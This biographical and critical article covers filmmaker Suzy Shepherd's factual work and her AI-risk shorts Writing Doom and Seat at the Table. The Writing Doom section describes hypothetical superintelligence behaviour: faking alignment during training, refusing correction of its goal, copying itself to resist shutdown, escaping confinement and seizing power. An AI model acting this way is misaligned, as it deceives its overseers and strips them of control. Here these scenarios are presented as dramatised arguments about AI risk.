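# Suzy Shepherd: from factual filmmaking to short films about AI risk

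## Factual films, editing and film school

Suzy Shepherd is a British film editor, writer and director. Her best-known work is *Writing Doom* (2024), a short fiction film about artificial superintelligence, but most of her earlier work was factual. *Writing Doom* came out on YouTube on 24 October 2024, as Pluimers noted in a first-anniversary blog post, *Writing Doom* (2025). The film won the Superintelligence Imagined contest of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. A second short about AI, *Seat at the Table*, followed in 2026.

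Both films draw on ideas from AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Three terms come up repeatedly.

*Superintelligence*, or ASI, means an AI system that outperforms the best human experts across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Ability alone doesn't ensure this. A system told to raise a shop's customer ratings could find a clever method that the shopkeeper didn't intend, such as asking only happy customers for a rating.

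*Existential risk*, or x-risk, means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The latter covers outcomes in which people survive but never regain the power to decide their future. The worry linking the three terms is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could cause either, and that nobody could stop it.

### Work for clients

*Suzy Shepherd*, a profile on the short-film site Shortverse, describes Shepherd as "an established film editor, producer, and director" who specialises in short documentary and factual work. It lists her clients as the University of Oxford, the World Health Organization (WHO), NHS England and the BBC, "among many others".

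The profile gives no titles. One Oxford film is easy to identify from other sources, but the public record has no films that match the other three clients. It is therefore unknown what those films were for or how large a part Shepherd had in each. A film for a health body could be a training video, a public information film or a record of a conference, and "the BBC" on a client list could mean a broadcast documentary or a short clip for a website.

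After making the AI films, Shepherd (2026) asked for a grant in *development time for next film project*, a post on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. One reason she gave was that without the money she would "get tied up in corporate work" and would have to finish it even after other funding came in. She seems to rely on this sort of client work for income when she doesn't have grants.

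Film databases don't fill the gap. ScreenSearch's *Suzy Shepherd* lists four titles under the name. Two, *Writing Doom* and the documentary *Queer Rural Connections*, are certainly hers. The other two, *Seed* (2025) and *Mischief Managed* (2017), are listed with Shepherd as director, but nothing else ties either to her, and such databases sometimes merge people who share a name. *Seed* could be a student project, since it would fall in the middle of Shepherd's time at film school, but that is a guess. Neither title belongs in a list of her confirmed work.

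### *Queer Rural Connections*

The Shortverse profile also mentions a documentary that Shepherd co-directed and edited, which premiered in 2022 at BFI Flare, the British Film Institute's LGBTQIA+ film festival. The profile doesn't name the film, but two other sources together identify it as *Queer Rural Connections*. TORCH's *Queer Rural Connections*, a page from Oxford's humanities research centre, lists Timothy Allsop, Kira Allmann and Suzy Shepherd as directors, and credits Shepherd and the production team Fresh Cut Video with the filming and editing. In Gaydio's *BFI Flare* (2022), a radio interview from the festival on 19 March that year, Allsop talks about *Queer Rural Connections* as a new documentary. The year, the festival and Shepherd's two roles all match, and there is no other candidate.

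The film began as part of a research project. According to Oxford Law Faculty's *Online Premiere*, Allmann, a postdoctoral researcher and artist at the university's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies, and Allsop, an actor, director and writer, led a project to collect life-story interviews with LGBTQIA+ people in the countryside. The interviews were to go into a free public archive at Oxford, and the team would adapt them into a theatre piece and a short documentary. The project's premise was that most portrayals of queer life come from cities, and one of its key objectives, according to TORCH, was to "decentre urban perspectives". The partners included the Museum of English Rural Life and the Museum of East Anglian Life, and TORCH announced screenings at both, followed by a national tour. A TORCH grant, Arts Council England and a Law Faculty research fund paid for the project, with help from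 donors on JustGiving.

According to Critic, Sir!'s database entry *Queer Rural Connections*, the finished film runs for 21 minutes and follows four people's stories in East Anglia. Its themes are the loss of queer spaces, how life has changed over thirty years, and what community means to people who live far from a city.

An archive can keep a whole interview, including digressions and second thoughts, but a 21-minute film with four people in it has about five minutes for each, less any narration. A life story covers decades, so the editor has to cut nearly all of it, and what stays has to make sense to someone who never heard the rest. The editor also has to decide whether to tell each story through to its end or to cut between the four, so that one person's account of a vanished meeting place sits next to another's. Cutting between people makes the common themes easier to see, but it breaks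 up each life story and turns each speaker into an example of a theme.

CGiii's brief, mostly scornful comment on *Queer Rural Connections* calls it "an amateur film" and objects that Suffolk is hardly remote. It also claims that living in the countryside is no longer an issue, but offers no evidence, whereas the project asked people. Its one complaint worth taking seriously is that dating apps and social media changed rural gay life and the film never mentions them. In its notice, the Law Faculty had promised a look at the effect of digital communications on queer rural spaces, and TORCH's title for the wider project included the word "technology". If CGiii is right about the omission, a whole strand of the research was dropped between the plan and the final cut. That may have been a sensible choice for such a short film, but viewers have no way of seeing that it was made.

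It is hard to tell how much of this Shepherd decided. Allsop narrated the film, has the writing credit in CGiii's listing, and spoke for it at the festival; Gaydio describes it as a long-term passion project of his. As one of three directors, Shepherd could have had anything from an equal say to responsibility for the film's look. The camera and editing credit is more definite. The Law Faculty's notice dates the online premiere to 16 August but gives no year, so the film may have premiered on YouTube before it premiered at the festival.

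### An MFA and a film about tigers

In the Manifund request, Shepherd wrote that "over the last 18 months" she had also been doing an MFA in film editing. She doesn't name the school, but her student credits come from Britain's National Film and Television School (NFTS). She mentions the course as part of her track record, alongside the two AI films, but doesn't say that it shaped them.

The request mentions an award from June 2026 that she had "just won", and its automated rating on Manifund is dated 14 October 2026, so the request was written between those dates. Counting back 18 months puts the start of her course between December 2024 and April 2025, after the release of *Writing Doom*. But a wildlife festival lists screenings of *Roar of the Tiger*, the best-documented film from her course, on Wednesday 23 and Thursday 24 April, days that match the calendar for 2025. Either Shepherd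 edited it almost as soon as she arrived, or "18 months" is a rough figure and the course began somewhat earlier.

*Roar of the Tiger* is a documentary of 25 minutes and 44 seconds about conflict between tigers and people in India. According to the National Film and Television School's synopsis, the country's tiger population is rising thanks to a conservation programme, clashes are rising with it, and people are looking for ways to share the land. The festival's synopsis adds that villagers may retaliate against the tigers. Tushar Bhojwani directed, produced and shot the film, and Shepherd edited it.

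Bhojwani spent 40 days living with communities around Pench Tiger Reserve in central India, as Dsouza reports in *What a Student From Bhopal Learned While Filming How Pench's Villagers Live*. He found that villagers' views of the tigers differ. Some people hate them and retaliate for the deaths of relatives or cattle. Others make a living from them as forest guides and safari drivers. The forest department has offered to relocate some villages closer to schools and hospitals, and a farmer in one of those villages told Dsouza, "We are both happy and not." A man who runs a canteen opposes moving because his customers come to see the tigers.

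An editor of factual film usually gets material like this without a finished script, and has to work out which story the footage can support from interviews, scenes the director happened to catch, and plenty of landscape. A director who has lived in a place for 40 days knows who everyone is and can forget that the audience doesn't. It helps that an editor who first sees the villagers on screen is in nearly the same position as the audience, and can notice when a scene only makes sense to someone who was there.

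Much of the work is then deciding what the viewer should know, and when. Dsouza's article opens with the death of a woman named Babita Uikey's husband. He saw a tiger near their village, spent the evening warning his neighbours about it, and then went into the forest himself, where it killed him. To understand why he went, the audience needs to know that families there live partly by gathering the flowers of the mahua tree, which come only between February and April, and that he expected to find more of them because his warning had kept everyone else at home. It also helps to know that a tiger tends to avoid a group but may attack a person alone. If the film explains all this before the death, the audience can see what is about to happen, rather than spending the saddest part of the story wondering why he went. Dsouza's article covers more than the film does, so the Uikeys may not be in the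 final cut, but any version of the subject has this problem.

The order of scenes also determines whose side a film seems to be on, even when every speaker gets equal time. A film that ends on a widow leaves a different impression from one that ends on a safari driver. If Shepherd's cut follows the order of the school's synopsis, it ends with attempts at a solution, several of which Dsouza describes. When a tiger attacks a family's breadwinner, the forest department gives a relative a job, and Babita Uikey now works there. Volunteers cycle from village to village with warnings, which one of them sings. At the festival of Raksha Bandhan, men in tiger masks go from door to door, and girls tie a thread on them and promise to protect them. These scenes are charming, but too much of them at the end would suggest that the problem is nearly solved, when by Dsouza's figures tigers killed 111 people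 in one district of neighbouring Maharashtra in 2022–23, up from 36 four years earlier.

Shepherd had a narrower role on this film than on *Queer Rural Connections*, where she also operated the camera and contributed to the direction. Here she is credited only as editor, and other students handled the sound, music and colour.

The Royal Television Society, a British forum for people who work in television, gave *Roar of the Tiger* two of its student awards on 12 June 2026. The film won the postgraduate prizes for Saving the Planet and editing, according to British Cinematographer's *Royal Television Society presents winners of Student Television Awards 2026* (2026). The NFTS took eight of the twelve postgraduate prizes that night. British Cinematographer's *Royal Television Society announces nominees for Student Television Awards 2026* (2026) lists two other nominees for Saving the Planet,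 *Chasing Coexistence* and *Escape*, both from the University of the West of England, and names Shepherd on the tiger film's team. The society published no shortlist for editing before the ceremony, so it's unclear which films competed for that prize. Of the two prizes, Shepherd claims the editing one as her own in the Manifund request.

She also writes there that films she worked on at the school had done well, "e.g. longlisted for the Student Oscars" (the Student Academy Awards). She doesn't say which film was longlisted, but it was very probably *Roar of the Tiger*, which Dsouza describes as a semi-finalist for the same awards. Shepherd refers to films in the plural, so there may have been another.

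## Writing Doom: a television writers' room takes on superintelligence

Little is known about why Shepherd turned from factual films to fiction with *Writing Doom*, or why she chose superintelligence as its subject. She doesn't seem to have written about how she first came across AI safety. The closest thing to an explanation is in *Seat at the Table*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum two years later announcing her second AI short, where she recalls getting into the subject "because it was interesting, not (just) because it was important". The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members count AI among the gravest dangers. Her remark fits *Writing Doom*, which consists mostly of people enjoying an argument.

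### The contest

On 31 May 2024 the Future of Life Institute opened a contest for creative work about superintelligence, with a deadline of 31 August. According to the contest's web page, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), every entry had to help its audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" Entrants could use any medium, and they submitted more than 180 entries. FAD Magazine, which ran the call for entries, quoted Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, calling art and other creative approaches "powerful tools for education" on the subject.

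Nine judges voted on the entries. They gave the most weight to how well an entry conveyed the risks to its intended audience, but also considered its scientific plausibility and how easily it could reach many people. The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000, then added a $20,000 grand prize for Shepherd's film, which it said had delivered the contest's key message while also being "a striking and entertaining piece of media". The other winners included a set of magazine covers from the future, a graphic novel about a crew flying home from Mars, and a video interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

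Two judges' comments on the film are public. Eddy Altmann, of the creative nonprofit Creative Conscience, thought it balanced being engaging with being informative, and that the characters' different perspectives would help viewers connect with it. Sofia Pires, whose background is in communications and brand strategy, praised the script for covering so many issues and singled out its chess example. Neither comment contains a complaint, though the institute trimmed Altmann's before publishing it. The judges were harder on some other entries. Justin Liang, who runs compliance for Google's hardware division, marked down a 34-minute video for its length, while *Writing Doom*, at 27 minutes, drew no such complaint in the published comments. Perhaps people will watch a drama for longer than a narrated explainer.

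The prize is good evidence that Shepherd did what the institute wanted. It is weaker evidence that the film's arguments are right, because the contest brief already stated that humanity should expect "to lose control by default" to machines more capable than people, and most of the judges worked in communications, the arts or AI policy.

Shepherd probably began the film for the contest, though this isn't certain. The rules barred work published before the deadline, so an unreleased script from 2023 would have been eligible. However, the institute noted on its page that the makers of another entry, an animated guide to AI risk, had produced part of it before the contest opened, and it made no such note beside *Writing Doom*. The script also echoes the brief. Max, the film's AI expert, defines superintelligence in much the same terms as the institute, and near the end he says that once people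 create something generally smarter than themselves, "we lose control by default". That phrase is common enough in AI safety that Shepherd could have picked it up elsewhere, or added it to a draft she already had. Three months is a short time to write, cast, shoot and edit a drama of this length, but it's more plausible for one set almost entirely in one room.

### Writers who need a villain

Writing Doom, listed at 27 minutes, follows the writers of a British political drama about intelligence services and future technology. They are starting on their sixth season, and the network's executives want the villain to be an artificial superintelligence. The head writer, Jerry (Mike Kelson), is unimpressed. With him are Anders, who studied international relations; Mimi, who joined last season; and Gail, the technology consultant. Max (Adam Lloyd-James) is new. He wrote fan fiction so popular that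 the show's fans petitioned to get him hired, and he is also doing a PhD in machine learning.

Shepherd gives the viewer's doubts about AI risk to television writers, who have a professional reason to raise them. Most introductions to the subject have a narrator, who leaves those doubts unanswered. A villain needs a motive, so the writers ask whether a machine can want anything. The heroes must be able to win, so they ask how to switch it off. Because the show is meant to be realistic, they object whenever Max's answer sounds far-fetched. They all need a plot by the end of the day, so the conversation continues whether or not they care about AI safety. The contest brief had suggested that entrants address sceptics' counter-arguments, and these drive nearly every scene of *Writing Doom*.

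The writers first disagree about what the executives have asked for. According to an online transcript of the film, they run through chatbots that put people out of work, terrorists with AI weapons, biased algorithms and autonomous drones. Max points out that in all of these a person is using the technology, or it is failing in some ordinary way. A real superintelligence would itself be the antagonist. One writer complains that such a villain would be too easy to defeat, the immediate reply is that it would be impossible, and the rest of the film is about which of them is right.

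An early objection in the film is that a machine can't want anything, so it can't be a villain. Gail answers that "want" is shorthand. People say that genes "want" to survive, and although genes have no desires, this correctly predicts what they do. If a system reliably steers towards some result, a person in its way has a problem whether or not the system is conscious. The film sets aside the question of machine consciousness in about four lines, which is probably the right amount for its purposes.

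### The chess machine

The writers next discuss why having a goal should make a machine dangerous. Max says it's very hard to specify exactly what humans want, so Jerry's side proposes winning at chess, a goal that seems too simple to go wrong.

This is Shepherd's version of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Bostrom's example sounds silly, and no one has encountered such an AI, whereas chess programs are real, widely known to beat people, and rarely feared.

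Max begins by explaining that in machine learning, the goal "win at chess" really means "increase the probability of winning at chess by as much as possible". In the everyday sense, a machine that already wins 99.9 per cent of its games has succeeded and can stop. But if its goal is to push the probability as high as it will go, it still has the remaining tenth of a per cent to pursue, and if more computing power would help even slightly, it has a reason to get more. The electricity for those computers might be running a hospital, but that doesn't affect the calculation, because the machine is maximising only its chance of winning.

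Stockfish, the chess program Max uses as his example, doesn't do this because, he explains, it isn't general enough. It can choose a chess move, but it has no concept of a power station. A system with the same goal and a broad understanding of the world could find options beyond chess moves. It could take over the world's computers and the electricity they need, and use them all to learn more chess. Someone asks how much chess there can possibly be to learn, and Max replies that there are more board states than atoms in the universe. In his scenario, homes and hospitals lose power, the internet goes down, food stops reaching the shops, and millions of people starve, even though the machine isn't malicious and hasn't misunderstood its instructions.

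A machine learning student should have got two of the details right. There are an estimated 10<sup>44</sup> or so legal chess positions, far fewer than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe; the famous comparison uses the number of possible *games*. Stockfish is also an odd example of a machine that learned to want to win, because it is largely a hand-written search program that uses a trained neural network to judge positions. Neither mistake hurts the argument, and even 10<sup>44</sup> positions are too many for any computer to check one by one.

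A more serious gap is that nobody proposes the obvious fix of giving the machine a limited target, such as winning 99.9 per cent of its games and then stopping. It would then have no reason to keep acquiring more computers forever. This wouldn't necessarily make the machine safe, because it could still meet the target by seizing the power grid. But many viewers will think of this fix first, and discussing it would have made a good exchange.

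One of the writers says a chess machine probably wouldn't do all this. Max changes the goal to curing cancer and shows that the same thing happens. If the best method is to simulate every possible drug, the machine needs every computer. Almost any ambitious goal carries this risk, because it is easier to reach with more resources, more control and no one able to interfere. AI safety researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, though the film never uses the term.

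Somebody then suggests a kinder goal, increasing happiness, and Max asks for a definition. When someone answers "dopamine," he imagines a trillion caged rats on a constant supply of heroin. The chess machine pursued exactly the goal it had, but here the goal itself is badly worded, and nobody in the room would endorse it once they saw it carried out.

### Knowing better and behaving well

The best short argument in the film is Gail's reply to the objection that such a clever machine would surely know what people meant. People know that sex evolved because it leads to babies, and they invented condoms anyway. Knowing the purpose behind a desire doesn't oblige anyone to serve that purpose, and an AI could likewise understand its makers' intentions in detail and still pursue something else.

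The comeback, which the script uses twice, is "But I do want to have babies." It's a joke but also a fair objection, and no one answers it properly. Contraception shows that a mind's goals can differ from what the process that shaped it selected for, but not by how much, and plenty of people still want children. Someone who hopes that AI training will produce roughly decent goals could find some comfort in the same analogy.

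The writers move on to supervision. Max explains that developers don't write values into a system but observe its behaviour in training and give it, in effect, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A system that shares their values would get a thumbs-up, but so would one that has merely worked out what they like to see. The second system could be helpful for years while businesses and governments came to depend on it, and turn on them only when nobody could stop it.

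Max answers the charge that this is contrived by asking his colleagues to imagine a five-year-old who has inherited a company worth billions and must hire an adult to run it. The child can watch the candidates for signs of dishonesty, but every candidate is cleverer than the child and knows they are being watched, so a crook could get the job. The next objection is that this may be possible but isn't very likely. Max replies that an adult who cares about the child will say no to ice cream for dinner every night, while a crook will say that ice cream is good for your teeth. The child will tend to prefer the crook, so the selection process favors dishonest candidates.

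The script doesn't explore one limit of the comparison. The adults arrive at the interview with their characters already formed, whereas developers shape an AI as they test it and might also be able to look inside it. Max thinks they can't yet do this to any useful extent. Asked how current AI systems form their goals, he says "we've basically no idea". This is strange, because a few minutes earlier he was confident that a chatbot really wants to predict the next token (the next fragment of text). He also mentions that some of the best counter-arguments in the field are that people misunderstand how goals work in the first place. If those counter-arguments are right, the chess machine is a poor guide to real AI systems. Jerry responds by asking what Max's PhD is in again. The joke is funny, and the film moves on without discussing its hardest problem.

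The writers discuss locking the machine up underground with no internet. Max compares the superintelligence to Einstein in a prison run by Neanderthals. Sooner or later, Einstein would win over a guard or spot a weakness in the cage that the Neanderthals couldn't see. Gail makes the more practical point that nobody would lock it up in the first place. She says companies are already connecting their models to the internet and letting them run code, though she adds that this doesn't work very well yet, which was a fair assessment in 2024.

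### Team Human loses

To get a story out of all this, the writers play a game they use for every season, in which one side moves for the heroes and the other for the villain. This time they swap their natural sides to make everybody think, and Gail, who writes newspaper pieces about how new technologies scare idiots, plays the superintelligence with Anders.

Team Human starts by telling the machine that its goal was a mistake and asking to correct it. The machine refuses. Gandhi would likewise refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone killed now. Team ASI then makes the same point with music. Human hearing may have become sensitive to harmony because it helped our ancestors judge their surroundings by sounds such as running water or birdsong, and guitar solos are an accidental result. But no one who learned this would agree to have their love of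 music removed, and to a superintelligence, destroying humanity might be like cutting down a tree to make a guitar. This is the only moment in the film when the audience is invited to imagine the machine's goal as something worth loving.

The heroes try to change the code by force, but the machine has already copied itself onto a million hard drives. They try to cut off the electricity, but that would mean persuading the whole world to do so at once, against an enemy no one can see. Jerry then demands to know how exactly the machine would kill everyone. Max doesn't know, just as he can't predict Stockfish's moves when he plays it, only that he is going to lose.

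Chess comes up again, this time as an argument about ability. The argument is right that a person can be sure of the result without being able to foresee the game. But chess players start with the same pieces. A good player who starts a queen up can beat a program that would otherwise beat him easily, and humanity would start with all the computers, factories and armies. Max's best reply is the one about the five-year-old, because a machine that hides its intentions doesn't have to fight until humanity has lost its head start.

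One writer protests that it isn't fair, and another agrees. Western stories, he says, train people to believe that they can overcome any enemy if they struggle enough, but in the real world "sometimes people just lose". Mimi suggests giving the superintelligence an off switch and sending the heroes to throw something into a volcano. The producers, reached by phone, tell the team to "drop the super" and do a normal AI story.

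The film could have ended bleakly there, but the writers decide to set the season in the present, before anyone has built a superintelligence, with heroes who try to halt the arms race and buy time for research and international agreements. Anders warns that a ceasefire doesn't always calm a conflict, and Mimi wonders about building a good superintelligence. The present-day setting neatly solves a storytelling problem that Shepherd must have faced too, since characters can only affect the outcome if the story happens early enough. But the solution comes in the last minute or two, after a very long losing streak, and Shepherd has since counted her own work among the AI stories that can demotivate people.

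### The podcast and the audience

Two weeks after the release, on 8 November 2024, Shepherd was the guest on a 63-minute episode of the institute's podcast, titled *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"*. The published description gives only topics and timestamps, not her views. About half an hour is on craft, including humour, concise writing, getting feedback and alternative characters. The feedback segment lasts more than eight minutes. The segment on alternative characters lasts more than nine, which suggests that the people in the writers' room could have been quite different. Another ten minutes are on popular video formats, and only three are on AI as a tool for filmmakers. The longest segment, at about 13 minutes, is on how people will find meaning in an increasingly automated world. *Writing Doom* hardly touches this subject, apart from Gail's remark that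 AI is already affecting writers.

The film drew a large audience for a half-hour conversation about AI alignment. Shepherd reported 1.2 million YouTube views in her 2026 funding request. That figure doesn't measure how many people watched to the end or how many were new to the ideas.

One blogger who did stay found the film through YouTube's recommendations and, in *[Repost from Linkedin] Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), called it the best entertaining content on AI they had seen in a while. They recommend it to people of any background, because only one character is an AI researcher and he avoids technical language. They are a little more cautious than Max about the conclusion, and think a misaligned AI may not cause extinction but is still extremely dangerous.

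Pluimers, a software developer, found the film interesting but pointed out that there is no good single definition of intelligence, let alone of superintelligence. The script is open to this objection, since one character declares that intelligence is just information processing power and, when asked how she knows, says that she just does. Max's definition avoids the problem because it is based on performance on tasks, but he also talks as though intelligence were a single scale, with ants near the bottom and no upper limit. Someone who doubts that such a scale exists will find the Einstein and Stockfish comparisons less convincing. Pluimers doesn't dismiss the danger, and adds that people might fail to shut down a superintelligence because they couldn't agree to do it. But he doubts that one will arrive in his lifetime.

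He also copied out some YouTube comments he liked. One viewer rewrites the scene in which Jerry asks how the machine would kill everyone. Max now writes a plan on paper and passes it to Gail, who is horrified and agrees that it would work, and neither will let Jerry see it. The rewrite is funny and shows that the viewer had noticed the hole, but it doesn't fill it, because the audience never sees the plan either.

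Several of these commenters already knew the subject. One had worked in machine learning since long before the current boom, another was studying it, and a third recommended Bostrom's book. But Shepherd wrote in her contest summary that she aimed to introduce the ideas to a broad audience. She has said she finds it difficult to tell how a film affects people who know little about AI, and has relied on anecdotes from viewers who showed them *Writing Doom*.

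## Seat at the Table and the project after it

*Seat at the Table* is 16 minutes long, a little over half the length of *Writing Doom*. Its exact release date is uncertain, but it was on YouTube by 30 June 2026, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a global halt to frontier AI development, recommended it in a newsletter. That newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), credits the release to Foregone Films, presumably Shepherd's own label, and calls the film "worth signal boosting".

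### Eva and Liam

In Shepherd's synopsis, Eva visits her father's AI company and meets Liam, its flagship system, whom she imagines as a polite, precocious child. The company's co-founder says that Liam 7 is too dangerous to release, and Eva starts to wonder whether her father can control what he has made.

The writers in *Writing Doom* talk about a superintelligence that never appears. An AI system is hard to film because there is little to see except text on a screen and a building full of computers. A child gives Eva someone to talk to and the audience a face to watch, but Eva invented that face. Liam's politeness could come from good intentions or from training in what people like to hear, and she can't tell which by looking at him. Max makes that point in *Writing Doom* with a speech about thumbs-ups, but here Liam's charm and good behavior can show it without a speech.

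The choice also reverses Max's comparison of humanity to a five-year-old who has to hire an adult, the AI, to run a company. Now the AI looks like the child, and the adults around him can easily assume they are in charge because they are used to being stronger than children and correcting them. If Liam is more capable than anyone in the building, those habits will mislead them.

The drawback is that some viewers may conclude that Liam just needs a good upbringing, or that it would be cruel to switch him off. Real children are born with a capacity for affection and shame, and most grow up into people who wouldn't hurt their families. Software doesn't start with that capacity, although a system trained on human writing can certainly pick up human manners. The worry about cruelty isn't foolish, but it is separate from the question of whether his makers can control him.

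Version numbers also differ from birthdays. A seven-year-old is the same person who was six last year, but developers may train a new version of a model largely from scratch, so good behaviour from Liam 6 would be weaker evidence about Liam 7 than a parent might expect. The film may include more than one version, since a reader who replied to Shepherd's forum post liked "the choice of making the models children".

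Eva also has to decide whom to believe. She presumably can't check the co-founder's warning herself, and the man arguing the other side is her father. Apart from the family tie, most people are in roughly her position when insiders disagree about AI. Max was the only machine learning researcher in the writers' room, so his colleagues never had to choose between two experts.

### Reaching people who know little about AI

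Shepherd made the film to teach people who know "fairly little about AI" about the current state of the technology and "what this technology actually is". *Writing Doom* was about a machine that nobody had built. MIRI says the new film is about "the real dangers of superintelligent AI", which is closer to MIRI's own campaign than to Shepherd's description. Both descriptions can be right if Liam 7 is the point at which a familiar product becomes something worse. Parts of the film may date quickly because it focuses on the present, while the chess machine in *Writing Doom* should be as good an argument in ten years as it was in 2024.

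She announced the film on the Effective Altruism Forum, where few readers probably fitted that description of the audience, so she asked them to show it to people they wished understood AI better. YouTube's recommendations could also help it reach such people, and a free film there can find a large audience. *The AI Doc*, a documentary that reached cinemas earlier in 2026, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. Its makers told MIRI that it earned more in that time than an average documentary does in its whole run. *Writing Doom* has had 1.2 million views. The comparison overstates YouTube's reach, because someone who leaves after a minute can count as a view and ticket buyers usually stay, but the gap is still very large.

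Shepherd also asked forum readers to report how their friends responded, since she had found such reports about *Writing Doom* "extremely helpful". These reports are biased, because people tend to be kind about a film when the friend who chose it is sitting next to them, and the friend may not bother to report an indifferent reaction. A writer can still learn things from them that a view count can't show, such as where a newcomer got lost.

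She would need a more systematic method to find out whether the film changes minds. MIRI's newsletter mentions a survey of people's views on existential risk before and after a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, MIRI's president. A similar survey for a 16-minute film would be cheap, though answers given right after watching wouldn't show what viewers believed a month later.

Research on other films doesn't settle the matter. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit in the effective altruism movement, asked the writer Elizabeth Cox in an interview whether there was solid evidence that stories have an impact. "Some," she replied, adding that none of the studies was impeccable. In one that she described, researchers used mentions in *The New York Times* to measure public awareness of *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 climate documentary with Al Gore, and compared them with an index of how threatening Americans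 found climate change. This method only works for films that newspapers mention often, so it would be no use for a short on YouTube.

### Rewriting the script

Early drafts of *Seat at the Table* focused more on the risks, and Shepherd "got into a real tangle with the writing". She got out of it by remembering that she had come to AI out of interest. She put "a sense of wonder" into the script, and thinks the film is far better for it.

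She doesn't explain the tangle, but the premise suggests it may have come from how sinister Liam seemed at the start. If he is sinister from the outset, Eva has no reason to like him and her father looks foolish for building him. Making Liam marvellous explains the father's pride, and means the co-founder's warning threatens something Eva would be sorry to lose.

Wonder is slightly risky in a film about danger, because a viewer enchanted by Liam may simply want a Liam of their own. But Shepherd's account is about how she managed to finish a good script, and she is the best witness to that. She doesn't claim to know whether the wonder also makes the warning more persuasive.

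### Two funders

Shepherd raised the money for *Seat at the Table* from the Future of Life Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant fund linked to effective altruism that supported work on existential risk. She doesn't say how much either gave.

She can't go back to the LTFF for her next film because the fund has closed. *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, a notice from EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, directs visitors to a replacement called the Transformative AI Fund.

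The Future of Life Institute has awarded Shepherd a prize, interviewed her and helped to fund *Seat at the Table*. The prize came before the funding, so there is no reason to think that a funding relationship influenced the judges. However, any praise the institute gives the film comes from one of its funders.

The money could also affect which films get made. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* funds creators to explain AI risks, and it starts from the position that companies are racing to build human-level AI "despite having no way to control it". *Seat at the Table* is about a man who may not be able to control his AI. Shepherd had been writing about that problem since *Writing Doom*, so the institute wouldn't have needed to ask her to change the script. But a filmmaker whose script showed that the worried co-founder was wrong would probably have had to look for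 money elsewhere.

It isn't known whether Shepherd's grant came through the accelerator, which requires creators to disclose its support. Either way, the programme might suit her next project, because its priorities since September 2026 include content on how people could lose control of advanced AI and how to turn away from what it calls the industry's "race-to-replace".

### Making prevention attractive

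Shepherd was already developing another project when *Seat at the Table* came out, though she said she might change the plan "if this one flops". She thinks AI stories, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". The usual remedy, getting people excited about how good the future could be, does "almost nothing" for her, so she wants to try "making prevention sexy". She calls the idea "a delicate little flame" and has kept it private.

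The Royal Society's *In conversation* (2026), an event notice for its Summer Science Exhibition in London, advertises an example of the remedy Shepherd dislikes, a hopeful vision of AI. It is an animated short from the *Financial Times*, written by its AI editor, Madhumita Murgia, about the good that AI could do for the environment, healthcare, culture and heritage. The notice presents the film as an answer to fears about jobs, democracy and fake content, and the film might well reassure someone who has those fears. But a person who worries that a superintelligence will escape human control already knows that AI could be very useful if it stays under control, and the promise of better medicine could be a reason to build it faster. This seems a stronger argument against relying on hopeful visions than Shepherd's, which is that they leave her cold "for some reason".

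The trouble with the early drafts showed that her own taste is a good guide to what she can write, but it is poor evidence of what would interest a million strangers. She offers no other evidence. One forum reader agreed with her that making prevention motivating was "important and underexplored", and offered to help with the script or the music. But people who read that forum need little persuading to take an interest in prevention.

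A speaker on the podcast Computer Says Maybe makes a similar complaint about doom, but would probably dislike Shepherd's films. Previewing a big-budget AI documentary, the speaker complained that it gets people riled up without giving them "anywhere to put the energy", which the speaker thinks leaves them paralysed and suits the AI companies. The speaker also dismisses stories about near-future AI as "speculative fantasies" that distract from the power these companies already have, and thinks the companies want people excited as well as scared. On that view, adding wonder or a more attractive kind of prevention wouldn't fix a film about superintelligence.

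The audience for *Writing Doom* shows that a story in which humanity loses can attract a lot of people. But nobody knows what those viewers did afterwards, so the film's popularity doesn't settle whether gloom demotivates people.

If viewers do give up, it may be less because of the gloom than because they have nothing to do about the risk. According to a standard theory in the psychology of health warnings, fear works best when people also hear about an effective action they can take themselves, and without one they tend to avoid the subject. A smoker can quit, but it's much less clear what someone should do after watching a film about superintelligence.

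MIRI's newsletter suggests actions such as asking political representatives to support an international halt or joining a march in San Francisco. These are ordinary political tasks, and making them appealing would take some skill. A thriller about a few brilliant people who stop a dangerous machine would be much easier to sell, but it could leave viewers feeling that such people had the problem under control, which might demotivate them as much as doom does.

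Prevention is also awkward to dramatise because when it works, nothing happens. Thrillers get round this with a bomb and a clock, so that the audience can see what the hero has prevented. A treaty or a delayed product launch doesn't show them that. The characters in *Writing Doom* decided to write about people trying to halt the arms race before anyone built a superintelligence, but the film ended before they had to work out a plot. From the little Shepherd has said, she may now have to work out such a plot herself.

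### The Manifund request

In 2026 she asked Manifund's donors to fund development, the stage at which she would find out whether this could work. The money would cover her time for research, structure and writing until she had something concrete to pitch to larger funders. She said the project's ultimate goal was to improve "public understanding of AI and the risks", and estimated that a quick grant would bring the film forward by about two to three months.

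Shepherd named two likely ways for the grant to fail. She might not reach a concrete pitch before the money ran out, or she might realise that the idea was unworkable or that she should be working on something else. She argued that either failure would lose only time and money, which would still have helped her work out what her next project should be. This is reasonable, since abandoning a weak idea on paper costs much less than abandoning it after a shoot. But it is hard for a donor to judge progress on this kind of work. Cox said that in her own sort of work, it can be unclear whether a project is heading in the right direction "until suddenly something shifts".

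The request doesn't describe the story, so donors had to go by Shepherd's record. The sum was apparently $10,000, a figure from an automated rating on the page, written by the AI model Claude. The rating is favourable, but it mostly repeats achievements Shepherd listed herself, so it isn't evidence of how good the films are.

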